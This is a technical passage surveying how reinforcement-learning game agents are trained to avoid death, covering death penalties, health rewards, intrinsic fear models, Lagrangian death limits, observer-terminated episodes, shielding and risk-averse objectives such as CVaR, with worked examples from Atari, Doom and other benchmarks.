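Roderick and colleagues saw similar collapses without any penalty. A deep Q-network could average more than 400 points in Breakout, then only about 200 after another large batch of training. They explain how a network can play worse even as its estimates become more accurate. Suppose two actions are worth 2 and 3 points, and the network estimates them at 0 and 1. Both estimates are too low, but the network picks the right action. If an update changes the estimates to 2 and 1, the first becomes exact and the second stays the same, but the network now picks the wrong action.

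Freezing the network after training is therefore a partial solution. A frozen network can't forget, and researchers commonly save the version that did best in tests, as Mnih's team did. But they normally choose that version by its score, and the best-scoring version may not be the one that dies least. Freezing also doesn't prevent deaths during training or help an agent that has to keep learning while in use. For this reason, some researchers keep a separate record of danger, an approach the next section discusses.

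### Rewards for staying healthy

An agent can learn more from damage than from death because damage is more frequent and usually follows soon after the mistake that caused it. In many games, enemies wear down the player's health gradually, so a reward based on health can penalize the agent several times before it dies.

In *Playing FPS Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lample and Chaplot (2016) used such rewards to train an agent for deathmatches in the shooting game Doom. The score in a deathmatch is the number of kills minus the number of suicides, which mostly happen when a player fires a rocket at something too close. Being killed by an opponent does not lower the score. They added small rewards for picking up health packs, weapons and ammunition, and small penalties for losing health and for shooting. They said they wanted to speed up learning, because kills are too rare and come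 too long after the actions that lead to them.

In three-minute games against ten computer-controlled opponents, the finished agent averaged 27.6 kills and 5.0 deaths, compared with 12.6 kills and 8.3 deaths for human players. Lample and Chaplot did not train a version without the health rewards, so these figures can't show what the rewards contributed.

They did test a related part of the design, a second network that took over from the fighting network to move around the map when no enemy was in sight. It was rewarded for collecting items and covering distance, and penalized for walking on lava. The table compares agents with and without this second network over 15 minutes of play. The last row subtracts suicides from kills, as the game does.

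| | Known map, without | Known map, with | New maps, without | New maps, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items collected | 14 | 46 | 62.3 | 94.7 |
| Kills | 167 | 138 | 32.0 | 43.0 |
| Deaths | 36 | 25 | 10.0 | 6.0 |
| Game score | 152 | 128 | 31.7 | 41.7 |

Deaths fell by 31% on the known map and by 40% on the new ones. Lample and Chaplot attribute the improvement on the known map to regular healing. On that map, however, the agent with the extra network also killed fewer opponents and scored lower, so a designer who looked only at the score would have rejected the safer agent. On the new maps, where players start with a weak pistol and have to find better weapons, collecting items improved both survival and score.

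Clark and colleagues' Mortal Kombat agent had a simpler health reward. It gained 1 for every tenth of a health bar it took from an opponent and lost 1 for every tenth it lost itself. The agent soon learned to dodge and relied on it heavily. Its health carried over from one fight to the next and was restored only after every third victory, so an early injury could also make it miss the rewards from later fights. Again, Clark and colleagues did not compare it with an agent that had only the penalty for losing.

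Like other shaping rewards, health rewards can create loops that an agent exploits. If the reward for finding a health pack exceeds the penalty for the damage it repairs, the agent can gain reward by repeatedly getting hurt and healing. A potential proportional to health prevents this because gains and losses cancel. But it also guarantees that the best policy stays the same, so the agent will still give up its last bit of health for enough points. To make the agent value health for its own sake, the designer has to give up that guarantee and check for loops.

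### Agents that avoid penalties by doing nothing

In an earlier design by Lample and Chaplot, the agent fired constantly on the chance that an enemy would walk into its line of fire. They tried to stop this by adding a penalty for using ammunition, but the agent kept firing when the penalty was small and never fired when it was large.

Lample and Chaplot reasoned that the agent couldn't reliably see its enemies. An agent that can't tell a good shot from a bad one has to treat them the same way, so the size of the penalty for using ammunition only determines whether it always fires or never does. They therefore also trained the network to recognise whether an enemy was on the screen, and the best ratio of kills to deaths rose from less than 2 to more than 4. A death penalty can similarly lead an agent that can't tell which moves are dangerous to take every risk or none.

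Lack of skill can likewise stop an agent from acting. Suppose leaving cover earns 1 point, the agent's future rewards are worth 10, and the designer has set a death penalty of 990, so that an agent loses 1,000 points in all when it dies. A skilled agent that dies on one sortie in 2,000 loses an average of half a point per sortie, which is less than the point it earns, so it should leave cover. A beginner that dies on one in five loses an average of 200 points per sortie and should stay where it is. But if it stays, it never gets the practice that would make the sortie worthwhile. For driving, Knox and colleagues address this problem by advising designers to start from a competent policy or raise the penalty gradually.

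A death penalty discourages exploration even more in games where points are rare. In Montezuma's Revenge, most published agents scored close to zero before 2016. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* gave an agent a bonus for unfamiliar situations, worth 0.5 for something entirely new and about 0.05 for something it had seen once. Within 50 million frames, the agent learned to get through 15 of the first level's 24 rooms, many of them full of traps. A death penalty of 10 would largely cancel this encouragement. With almost no points to gain, a bonus of 0.5 would justify only about a 5% risk of death, and a beginner's first attempt to pass a trap is far more dangerous than that.

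Demonstrations by a skilled player are another solution, because the agent doesn't have to find the safe route by dying on the wrong ones. Pohlen and colleagues drew a quarter of each training batch from recordings of an expert. Their agent was the first to complete the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, and it set a new record in Pitfall!, another game with rare rewards, after training on only five recorded games. They didn't combine the recordings with a death penalty, but learning from an expert gives an agent the kind of early competence that a large penalty requires.

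Designers can also penalise inactivity. In Mario Kart, Clark and colleagues gave their agent 1 point for each of the 100 checkpoints on a lap. It lost 0.01 for every frame it spent below 65 kilometres per hour, and after more than 80 such frames the episode ended with a penalty of 10. The agent still tended to neglect the items that players use to block or slow down their rivals, probably because most of them help only much later. Clark and colleagues added a point for using an item, whether or not using it was a good idea.

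## Learned danger signals and limits on deaths

An agent receives the penalty for dying only at the fatal step, and a network that has learned to avoid the penalty can forget how to after a long stretch of safe play. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) addresses both problems with a second network that learns to recognise danger before it is fatal. In other researchers' methods, the designer sets a limit on deaths, and training adjusts the penalty until the agent stays within that limit.

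### Intrinsic fear, step by step

Intrinsic fear starts from an ordinary deep Q-network. The designer decides which events are catastrophes (in the Atari tests, every lost life) and chooses a fear radius, which is how many decisions before a catastrophe count as dangerous.

Suppose the radius is 5 and the agent loses a life at decision 200. The software puts the last five states in a danger buffer and the earlier ones in a safe buffer. The second network, the fear model, trains on batches drawn half from each buffer, with the label 1 for danger and 0 for safety. For any state *s*, it then gives a number *F*(*s*) between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that a catastrophe is close. The Q-network's learning target after an ordinary step becomes

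$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - \lambda F(s'),$$

where λ, the fear factor, sets how many points full fear costs. After a fatal step, the target is *r* − λ. Lipton and colleagues raised λ gradually from zero, because training was more stable that way.

Deaths become rare as the agent improves, so the danger buffer can keep all of them. The fear model keeps training on old deaths long after the Q-network's memory has dropped them. Lipton and colleagues also tried the simpler remedy of training the Q-network more often on catastrophic states, but it did no better than ordinary deep Q-learning.

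Drawing half of every batch from the danger buffer also makes the fear model overestimate risk. Suppose 2% of the states an agent visits are dangerous, and from one particular position it dies within five decisions 10% of the time. A perfectly trained fear model would rate that position at about 0.84 instead of 0.1.

### What fear can cost in points

When an agent leaves a state, potential-based shaping restores the reward it subtracted when the agent entered. The fear penalty is never returned, so it can change which policy is best. Lipton and colleagues proved a limit on the resulting loss, assuming that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the fear model is accurate, and that the best policy for the original score is in the danger zone with probability at most ε. Under these assumptions, the policy that is best with the fear penalty loses at most λε points per decision on the original score.

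The fear penalty would lower the score of the best policy for the raw score by at most λε per decision. The policy that is best with the penalty included does at least as well when both are penalized. Its raw score is no lower than its penalized score, because the penalty only subtracts.

If λ = 0.5 and the best policy spends 1% of its time near danger (ε = 1%), the loss is at most 0.005 points per decision, or 5% of the 0.1 points earned by the agent from earlier sections. But if the best policy spends a fifth of its time near danger, the permitted loss is 0.1 points per decision, which is everything that agent earns, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Many games put their points next to danger. The fish in Seaquest are both targets and hazards, and in Freeway the only points are on the far side of a busy road. A larger fear radius gives earlier warning, but it also increases the permitted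 loss because it counts more of the game as dangerous. The theorem also does not limit how often the agent dies.

A constant fear penalty, like any steady negative reward, can make dying more rewarding than surviving. If the agent earns 0.1 points per decision somewhere that the fear model rates at 0.4, a fear penalty of 0.2 leaves it losing 0.1 per decision, while dying subtracts 0.5 only once.

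### Five tests, and the trouble with Seaquest

Lipton and colleagues designed the first test, Adventure Seeker, to make ordinary deep Q-learning fail. A player walks along a slope and at every turn earns a reward equal to its height, which ranges from 0 to 1. If it goes past either end, it falls off. The ordinary agent soon learned to stay on the hill, but with more training it began always walking uphill and over the edge. With a fear radius of 5 and a fear factor of 40, all the agents stopped dying within 14 runs.

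In Cart-Pole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and earns 1 for each step the pole stays up. With a short fear radius, some agents survived for millions of steps and others kept failing. In the bad runs, the fear model predicted danger exactly five moves before the fall, too late to correct. Lipton and colleagues therefore widened the radius to 20, and the agents far outperformed ordinary ones.

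The experiments on the three Atari games used a radius of 5 and a fear factor of 0.5. In Asteroids, the agent with fear scored more and died less. In Freeway, an ordinary agent exploring at random scored nothing in a few thousand games, while the agent with fear quickly learned to cross the road. So fear can help even in games where playing well is dangerous and the theorem gives only a weak guarantee.

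In Seaquest, the agent with fear scored significantly more than the ordinary agent but lost lives at about the same rate. Lipton and colleagues suspect that it had learned to trade deaths for reward. They didn't test this, but the break-even risk makes it plausible. If a death already loses the agent 10 points of future play, a fear factor of 0.5 adds half a point to that loss at the fatal step, which lowers the break-even risk for one point from 10% to 9.5%. Fear also subtracts points before that step. Two decisions in a place rated 0.5 subtract half a point in total, and an agent will accept that penalty to get a fish worth one point.

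A more benign explanation is that the agent got better at shooting and scored more points per life. Either way, a designer who looked only at the score would have concluded that the danger signal was working.

### Teaching fear by example

Lipton's agents had to die to fill the danger buffer. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) instead supplied the examples themselves, recording 38 short sequences in which an agent approaches a fatal place and 38 in which it heads elsewhere. A network with an external memory learned from these to estimate how closely the agent's latest moves resembled the dangerous sequences. If the resemblance passed a threshold, the agent received a negative reward.

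The test environment was Sidewalk, a small three-dimensional world in which episodes last at most 150 steps, death ends the episode without a penalty, and the agent earns a reward only by reaching the goal. With a low threshold, the agent receives a penalty for even a faint resemblance to the examples. Sanchez and colleagues compare the result to generalised anxiety disorder, because the agent avoided so much that it seldom made progress.

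The figures are better evidence of the over-avoidance than of the method's success. Episodes averaged 115 steps without fear, 129 at a threshold of 0.25, 135 at 0.60 and 108 at 0.95. Agents survived longest at the middle threshold, which doesn't quite fit the comparison with anxiety. At all three thresholds, the average reward for reaching the goal was 0.001 or less, compared with 0.77 for earlier agents that had a known good policy to guide them. Since the agents almost never reached the goal, nearly every episode that ended early must have ended in death, even though the fear signal itself could be learned without any deaths.

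Sanchez and colleagues also tested an older signal based on single images. It penalized the agent by about half a point per step, so the agent scored best by ending the episode, and the average episode shrank to 61 steps.

*Modeling Survival in model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Moazami and Doerschuk, 2020) does not use the score. Its agent predicts the state that each possible action would lead to and picks the action with the least dangerous result. It learned Cart-Pole in far fewer steps than standard methods, but Cart-Pole gives a point for every step alive, so surviving longer is the same as scoring higher. In Space Invaders, where the two differ, such an agent would have little reason to leave its shield.

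### A limit in place of a price

A designer may know how many deaths are acceptable without knowing how many points a death should cost. In a constrained decision process, the agent receives a reward and, separately, a cost, such as 1 for each death. The aim is

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d,$$

where *J*_R is the average return, *J*_C the average number of deaths per game and *d* the limit. The usual approach, which *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) sets out, replaces the limit with a price μ, called the Lagrange multiplier:

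$$\min_{\mu \ge 0} \max_\pi \left[ J_R(\pi) - \mu\,(J_C(\pi) - d) \right].$$

The term μ*d* is the same for every policy, so the agent can train in the ordinary way on its reward minus μ for each death, as *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) describes. Meanwhile, the software keeps adjusting the price:

$$\mu \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \mu + \alpha\,(\text{deaths per game} - d)\big),$$

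where α sets the size of the adjustment. The price rises while the agent dies too often and falls while it dies less than the limit allows.

Suppose safe play is worth 10 points and every game starts with an optional gamble. An agent that dies in the gamble keeps the prize but forgoes the 10 points from safe play.

| Choice | Average score | Deaths per game |
|---|---|---|
| No gamble | 10 | 0 |
| Small gamble: 1 point, 2% risk | 10.8 | 0.02 |
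| Large gamble: 3 points, 20% risk | 11 | 0.2 |

The designer allows 0.05 deaths per game and sets α to 10. At first μ is 0, and the agent takes the large gamble, which exceeds the limit by 0.15 deaths per game. μ therefore rises to 1.5. The large gamble is now worth 10.7 and the small one 10.77, so the agent switches to the small one. The multiplier acts as a death penalty of 1.5 points, which nobody had to guess in advance.

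But the agent now dies less often than the limit allows, so μ falls by 0.3 per round. When μ reaches 0.9, the large gamble is the better choice again. The agent takes it for one round, and μ jumps to 2.4. From then on, the agent takes the large gamble in one round out of six, averaging exactly 0.05 deaths and 10.83 points. No policy within the limit scores more. A score-maximising agent uses the deaths it is permitted to raise its score, whereas a fixed penalty of 5 would have kept it to the small gamble and 0.02 deaths.

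Real training shows similar swings. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) liken the usual update of the penalty weight to a controller that responds only to the sum of past errors, so the weight rises late and then overshoots. They used PID control instead, which also responds to the current excess over the limit and to how fast that excess is changing.

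### Limits tested in Doom

*HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) compares these methods on six tasks built with the engine of the shooting game Doom. In Volcanic Venture, the agent collects items among pools of lava. In Precipice Plunge, it earns points for descending into a cave, either by taking a staircase or by jumping and hurting itself. In Collateral Damage, it fires rockets at enemies who stand among bystanders. The table gives average results on the easiest level after 500 million training steps.

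| Training method | Volcanic Venture: score, health lost | Precipice Plunge: score, health lost | Collateral Damage: score, bystanders killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 51.6, 172.9 | 243.4, 475.6 | 78.6, 41.1 |
| Usual multiplier | 42.4, 52.0 | 147.2, 45.0 | 29.1, 5.6 |
| PID multiplier | 45.2, 50.5 | 231.5, 43.9 | 43.3, 5.0 |

In Precipice Plunge, the agent with the PID multiplier scored 5% lower than the agent trained on score alone and took 91% less damage, because it could reach the same place by the staircase instead of jumping. In Collateral Damage, where each rocket that earns a point may also kill a bystander, it scored 45% lower. On the hardest level of Precipice Plunge, where the pillars move up and down, it scored 54, compared with 487 for the agent trained on score alone.

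A fixed penalty sometimes did better. With a penalty of one point per unit of health lost, the agent scored 237.7 in Precipice Plunge and lost only 0.7 health. But in Remedy Rush, where the agent collects medicine and avoids poison, doubling the penalty from 1 to 2 reduced the score from 18.3 to zero. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) reports the same sensitivity in a simulated robot. With a penalty of 1, the robot still did a great deal of what the penalty was meant to prevent, and with a penalty of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

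Tomilin and colleagues also tried a limit of zero, with immediate and severe consequences for any violation. In Volcanic Venture, for example, touching lava became fatal. The agent with the usual multiplier scored close to zero in five of the six tasks. It scored 1.2 in Volcanic Venture, compared with 15.5 for the agent trained on score alone. It had become too cautious to learn how to play safely. Tomilin and colleagues suggest that future work try lowering the limit step by step.

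Precipice Plunge was the exception. There the agent with the multiplier learned to take the stairs and scored 194, while the agent trained on score alone jumped at once, ended its episode and scored 38. Since the careful route earned five times as many points, the jump must have resulted from poor learning or the short horizon set by Tomilin and colleagues' discount factor of 0.99, rather than from using score as the reward.

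A limit on deaths is a target for the trained agent, and agents can exceed it during training. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) measured this with a simulated racing car that must reach goals without running into hazards. The violation rate during training was 81% with the usual multiplier, 72% with PID control and 47% with the more elaborate controller that the paper proposes.

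Some agents never meet their limit. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), a deep Q-network with a multiplier controlled a simulated quadrotor drone under a 1% limit on safety violations. Its best version violated the safety condition 35% of the time and its final version 59%. An agent that does meet its limit meets it only on average, so it can still play a few terrible games among many safe ones.

### An observer who ends the game

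Sometimes a designer can't write down what counts as dangerous but knows when to stop the agent. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, model a person who watches and may end the episode at any step. Every action has a cost that the agent can't see. If the costs so far add up to *C*, the observer stops the agent with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\,b-C}},$$

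where *b* represents the observer's patience. With *b* = 5, the chance of a stop at each step is 0.7% when *C* is 0, 12% when it is 3, and 50% when it is 5.

The agent trains three networks to estimate the hidden costs. It learns from every step, because a step where the observer does nothing is evidence that the costs are still low. It uses the lowest of the three estimates, which encourages it to try actions it knows little about. It also discounts future rewards by its estimated chance of still being in the game when they arrive.

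Tennenholtz and colleagues tested this in MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. In Space Invaders, the simulated observer disliked near misses by enemy bullets. An agent that ignored the stops averaged 5.2 points, one with a fixed penalty for each stop averaged 7.6, and one that learned the hidden costs averaged 9.7. In Seaquest, the averages were 0.6, 0.4 and 1.4, in the same order. For a driving game, five people marked when continual discomfort would have led them to stop the car, and a model trained on 512 of these decisions served as the observer. The averages were 4.9, 7.4 and 8.3. These are all scores, so they don't show whether the agents upset the observer less often or just earned more before each stop.

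Tennenholtz and colleagues argue that avoiding the observer's stops and maximising reward are aligned goals, because an agent that lasts longer can collect more. Like the argument that dead players score nothing, this is weak when the agent has little left to lose. An agent that the observer is already close to stopping loses little by taking a prize and being stopped. In the driving game, the observer forgets mistakes after 30 decisions, so an agent in this position has some reason to avoid making more.

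### What the designer has to know

These methods require different kinds of knowledge in advance, and they differ in what has to go wrong before the agent learns.

| Method | What the designer supplies | What the agent goes through first |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed death penalty | the price of a death in points | deaths |
| Intrinsic fear | a way to recognise a death afterwards, a fear radius and a fear factor | deaths, and more if the network forgets |
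| Fear taught by example | labelled examples of danger and safety, and a threshold | no deaths for the fear signal itself |
| Limit on deaths | a count of deaths and an acceptable average | deaths, often above the limit |
| Observer | someone who will stop the agent | many stops, which need not be deaths |

Intrinsic fear and limits on deaths need little extra information in video games, because the software can usually report a death. The hard part is choosing the size of the fear factor or the limit. A limit is easier to choose, because "one death in twenty games" means the same thing in every game, while the significance of a half-point penalty depends on how the game is scored.

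A designer who knows more can block dangerous actions instead of penalizing them, an approach called shielding. In *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) have an agent learn a model of the game and use it to simulate what would happen under its current policy. If the simulated futures are too dangerous, a second policy trained only to avoid danger takes over. This greatly reduced violations in a small set of Atari games, but it needed experts to label the unsafe states. It also needs many simulations, since even with a perfect model, estimating the risk to within five percentage points with 95% confidence takes 738 simulated futures.

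Their later method turns a limit for the whole game into a limit for each decision. If the designer accepts a 1% risk over 1,000 decisions, the agent may take an action only if the risk of disaster is below 0.001% when the backup policy takes over afterward. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) shows how the guarantee depends on the agent's information about the game. If the agent has the game's exact probabilities, it can keep to the limit from the first move of training. If it has to estimate them from experience, the guarantee becomes statistical. If it estimates the danger directly, without a model of the game, the proof covers only its eventual behavior, not deaths during training.

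## Risk-averse objectives: caring about bad games as well as the average

A player has 100 points and may stop at any time. Each round has a 51% chance of doubling the score; otherwise the player dies and loses everything. Playing one round gives an average of 0.51 × 200 = 102 points, 2% more than stopping. The same 2% gain applies at any score, so an agent that maximises its expected score never stops.

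After 20 rounds the average score is 148.6 points, about 1.49 times the start, but no player has a score close to that. A player has a 0.51²⁰ chance of surviving all 20 rounds, or about 1.4 in a million. Survivors have nearly 105 million points each, and everyone else has none. With unlimited rounds, the agent is certain to die eventually, even though each decision to play raises its expected score.

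The agent plays on because its objective is risk-neutral, which means it depends only on the average score and not on how scores are spread around it. More training wouldn't change this, because playing on is the best policy for the expected score. A lower discount factor wouldn't either, because if the reward is the change in score, the next round always has a positive expected reward, however little the agent values later ones.

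### Other objectives on the same game

One remedy is to have the agent maximise the mean score minus a penalty of *k* times the variance, which is the average squared distance of the score from its mean. In the doubling game, the first round adds 2 points to the mean and about 10,000 to the variance. With *k* = 0.0001, the penalty is about 1 point, so the agent plays. A second round would add about 2.04 points to the mean but 2.08 to the penalty, so the agent stops after the first. Any positive *k* stops the agent eventually, because the variance roughly doubles with each round while the mean grows by 2%.

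A variance penalty also treats unusually good outcomes as risk. Suppose an agent with 10 points finds a free ticket with a 1% chance of winning 1,000 more. The ticket adds 10 points to the mean and 9,900 to the variance, so with *k* = 0.01 the penalty is 99 points and the agent refuses the ticket. This violates monotonicity, one of four properties of a "coherent" risk measure listed in *On the Approximation and Convergence of Distributional Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Yu, Xiao and Ying, 2024). Monotonicity implies that an option should never rank below another if it turns out at least as well in every case.

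A utility function works differently. It converts each score into a measure of how much that score is worth, and the agent maximises the average utility. If the function flattens out as scores rise, extra points matter less and less, which makes the agent risk-averse. A common choice is exponential utility,

$$U(x) = 1 - e^{-\beta x},$$

where a larger β means more caution. With β = 0.00001, the agent goes on doubling while it has fewer than about 4,000 points. Starting from 100, it stops at 6,400 if it gets that far, which happens 1.8% of the time. Logarithmic utility is stricter here. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the agent refuses any round that could leave it with nothing.

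Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average score over the worst fraction α of games. With α = 1, it is the ordinary average. With α = 0.25, it is the average of the worst quarter of games. After one round of doubling, those games all score zero, so the agent never plays. But it would accept a doubling if the risk of death were below 12.5%. An agent that maximises its worst possible score would refuse even at a risk of one in a billion.

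The table compares these objectives for a player with 100 points.

| Objective | Largest risk of death accepted for one doubling | Behaviour when the risk is 49% |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 50% | never stops |
| Average minus 0.0001 × variance | 49.5% | plays one round |
| Exponential utility, β = 0.00001 | 49.97% | doubles until it has 6,400 points |
| Logarithmic utility | 0 | never plays |
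| CVaR, worst quarter | 12.5% | never plays |
| Worst case | 0 | never plays |

Like the size of a death penalty, *k* and β have to suit the scale of a game's points, whereas the CVaR level doesn't depend on it. In the running example, where a life is worth 10 points, CVaR over the worst quarter cuts the break-even risk for a one-point prize from 10% to 2.5%. (This assumes that playing on yields exactly 10 points every time.)

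### One long run against many short ones

The doubling game is extreme because a single loss is final. *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2023) studies a milder game in which the score never reaches zero. A player starts with 100 points and repeatedly tosses a fair coin. Heads adds 50% to the score and tails removes 40%, so the average score grows by 5% per toss.

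But one head and one tail, in either order, multiply the score by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. A typical player therefore loses about 10% every two tosses. Baumann and colleagues simulated ten players for 1,000 tosses, and all ten ended with almost nothing. The average grows because of a few extremely lucky players, who are too rare to turn up among ten.

A process is ergodic when the average over many players at one moment equals the average over one player's long run. Rewards in the coin game are not ergodic. Baumann and colleagues also give the example of Russian roulette. If many people play one round each, one in six dies, but a single person who keeps playing is sure to die.

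They then let an agent choose what fraction of its score to stake on each toss, and trained it with a standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation. One version received the change in score as its reward, a second received the change in the logarithm of the score, and a third used a transformation that the software had learned from data. The table gives results over 100 runs of 1,000 tosses.

| Reward in training | Median final score | Mean final score |
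|---|---|---|
| Change in score | 0.00025 | 115 |
| Change in the logarithm of the score | 5,645 | 15,883 |
| Change in a learned transformation of the score | about 17,500 | about 957,000 |

The agent trained on the score did worst even by the mean, which its training maximised, because 100 runs are too few to include the rare huge wins. When Baumann and colleagues ran its policy a million times, the mean rose to about 48,000. An evaluation over a normal number of games can therefore miss the outcomes that made a risky policy attractive in training.

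In theory, an agent that maximises its average score should stake everything on every toss. An agent that maximises the average logarithm of its score should stake 25% of its score, a result known as the Kelly criterion. Its score then grows by about 0.6% per toss in the long run. If the doubling game allowed partial stakes, the agent should stake only 2% of its score per round under the same rule.

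Exponential utility did badly in the coin game. With a risk-averse setting, the agents consistently learned to stake nothing, so they kept their 100 points but gained none. Baumann and colleagues explain that this utility suits returns whose growth slows over time, whereas returns in the coin game compound.

Few arcade games let a player bet a fraction of the score. Points are usually added rather than multiplied, so there is no particular reason to use the logarithm, and a designer would have to learn a transformation from data. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) identifies the need for a whole trajectory of returns as a key limitation of that approach. Baumann and colleagues' closest test to a game with death was Cart-Pole, where an episode ends when the pole falls. After they doubled the length of the pole, the agent with the learned transformation did only slightly better than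 an ordinary one.

The average is still the right measure for a researcher who tests an agent on thousands of games, but it matters much less to someone who has one NetHack character and wants it to survive.

### Can an ordinary reward express risk aversion?

Calculating the change in the logarithm of the score requires the score so far. Standard reward functions are Markovian, which means they depend only on the current state and action. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) asked whether such a reward could make an agent risk-averse, so that it prefers, for example, a certain 5 points to an equal chance of 11 or 0.

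They proved that it generally can't. Take two reward functions with discounted returns *G*₁ and *G*₂, and suppose that both rank every conceivable sequence of states and actions in the same order. If the discount factor is at least 0.5, then

$$G_1 = b\,G_2 + a$$

for some constants *a* and *b*, with *b* positive. A designer can therefore stretch or shift the return by changing the reward, but can't bend it into a curve. This rules out exponential, logarithmic, power and quadratic utility.

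A Markovian reward always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, but a risk-averse agent may also need to take into account what it has already won. In the doubling game, the agent with exponential utility plays on at 3,200 points and stops at 6,400, although the odds are the same.

The result covers every conceivable sequence, including those that the game's rules make impossible. If only possible sequences count, there are exceptions. In a game shaped like a tree, for example, only one route leads to each state, so knowing the state is enough to know the past. Skalse and Abate reply that a designer would need detailed knowledge of the game to use such an exception, and that the reward would not produce the same behaviour in a different game.

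Second, Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank all policies correctly, not just to make the right policy best. They chose this stricter standard because training seldom finds the best policy, so the ranking of the others matters too. Under the weaker standard, a designer who already knows exactly which cautious policy they want could write a reward for it, since any policy that always takes the same action in the same state is optimal under some Markovian reward. The condition on the discount factor is hardly restrictive, since researchers typically use 0.9 or more.

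The natural reply is to add the current score to the state. The reward for each step can then be *U*(new score) − *U*(old score). Without discounting, these rewards add up to *U*(final score) − *U*(starting score), as in potential-based shaping. With β = 0.00001, an agent at 6,400 points would gain 0.058 by doubling its score and lose 0.062 by dying. If it has a 51% chance of doubling and a 49% chance of dying, it loses slightly on average by continuing, so it stops. The theorem still holds, because adding the score changes the definition of the state. That change may be small in Atari games that show the score on the screen, provided the network can read it.

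CVaR needs one more step, because which games count as the worst depends on the policy. Writing *Z* for the return, the standard formula is

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \max_s \left( s - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(s-Z,\,0)\big] \right).$$

Here *s* is a target score, and the agent is penalized only for scoring below it. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* (Lim and Malik, 2022) describes a procedure that Bäuerle and Ott published in 2011. It fixes a target and finds the policy with the smallest average shortfall, which is an ordinary learning problem once the state includes the number of points still needed. It then moves the target to the score that separates the worst fraction α of that policy's games from the rest, and repeats both steps until the policy and target stop changing.

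### Learning the whole spread of scores

An ordinary deep Q-network estimates only the average return of each action, while a distributional method estimates the possible returns and their probabilities. Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues did this with quantiles in *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The 0.1 quantile of an action's return is the level below which one outcome in ten falls. Their network takes the state and a fraction τ between 0 and 1, and outputs the τ quantile of the return for each action.

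The network learns a quantile through a loss that penalises errors unequally. For τ = 0.1, an estimate that is too high is penalised nine times as heavily as one that is too low by the same amount. The estimate therefore settles at a level that about 90% of outcomes exceed.

To choose an action, the agent draws 32 values of τ at random, averages the corresponding quantiles for each action, and takes the action with the highest average. Drawing τ from the full range makes the agent risk-neutral, while drawing only from 0 to 0.1 makes it compare actions by the worst tenth of their outcomes. Suppose one action always returns 10 points and another returns 15 with a probability of 80% and nothing otherwise. Over the full range, the averages are 10 and 12, so the agent takes the second action. Over the lowest tenth, they are 10 and 0, so it takes the first. The designer can therefore adjust the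 agent's caution by changing the range of τ, without changing the reward.

Lower quantiles reflect only the dangers the agent has encountered. Dabney and colleagues distinguish the randomness of the game from uncertainty about the estimates, and the distribution captures the first but not the second. If an agent has never met a particular trap, its lower quantiles don't include deaths from that trap, however much weight it gives them.

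Learning the distribution raised scores even without risk aversion. Across 57 Atari games, the risk-neutral version had a median human-normalized score of 218%, compared with 79% for the original deep Q-network.

Dabney and colleagues then tested agents with different attitudes to risk on six games: Asterix, Assault, Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man, Q\*bert and Space Invaders. Both risk-averse agents clearly beat the risk-neutral agent in Asterix and Assault. The more cautious of the two, which used CVaR over the worst tenth of outcomes, did somewhat worse in Q\*bert and Space Invaders. A risk-seeking agent did significantly worse than the neutral one in three of the six games. Copying how people misjudge probabilities made almost no difference.

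The risk-averse agents sometimes had higher average scores than the risk-neutral agent, which is odd because the risk-neutral agent was the one trained to maximise the average. Dabney and colleagues call the reason an open question, but suggest that risk aversion may act as a rule of thumb for staying alive longer, which in many games goes with scoring more. That would fit the many agents in this literature that died because they had learned poorly, not because they took a risk worth taking. But Dabney and colleagues reported scores, not deaths or survival times, so their experiment doesn't test this.

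### Cautious steps and bad games

Several later papers showed that an agent that picks the action with the best lower quantiles at every step does not, in general, maximise the CVaR of its score.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) give a two-round example in *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* In each round, the agent can either gamble, with a 90% chance of winning 100 points and a 10% chance of losing 10, or give up 5 points to avoid the gamble. The agent aims to maximize its average score over the worst tenth of games.

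The usual method works backward from the last round. In that round, the worst tenth of gambles all lose 10 points, so the method chooses the certain loss of 5 instead. With that choice fixed, gambling in the first round would leave a total of −15 in the worst tenth of games, while taking the certain loss again would leave −10. The method therefore takes the certain loss in both rounds, and every game ends at −10.

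Gambling twice is far better. The agent loses both gambles in only 1% of games, so the worst tenth of games is that 1% at −20 and another 9% at 90, which average 79. (Zhou and colleagues print 7.9, but the definition gives 79.) The usual method never finds this policy because it counts a second-round loss as a disaster even when a first-round win would more than cover it.

If the usual method optimises some other sensible quantity, the obvious candidate is nested CVaR, which applies CVaR at every step to the reward plus the risk-adjusted value of the next state. This can be much more pessimistic than the CVaR of the whole game. In an example from Lim and Malik, an agent scores 1 unless two pieces of bad luck both occur. If each has a probability of 30%, the agent scores 0 in 9% of games, and its worst quarter of games averages 0.64. Nested CVaR gives 0, because the worst quarter of outcomes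 at each step is all bad luck.

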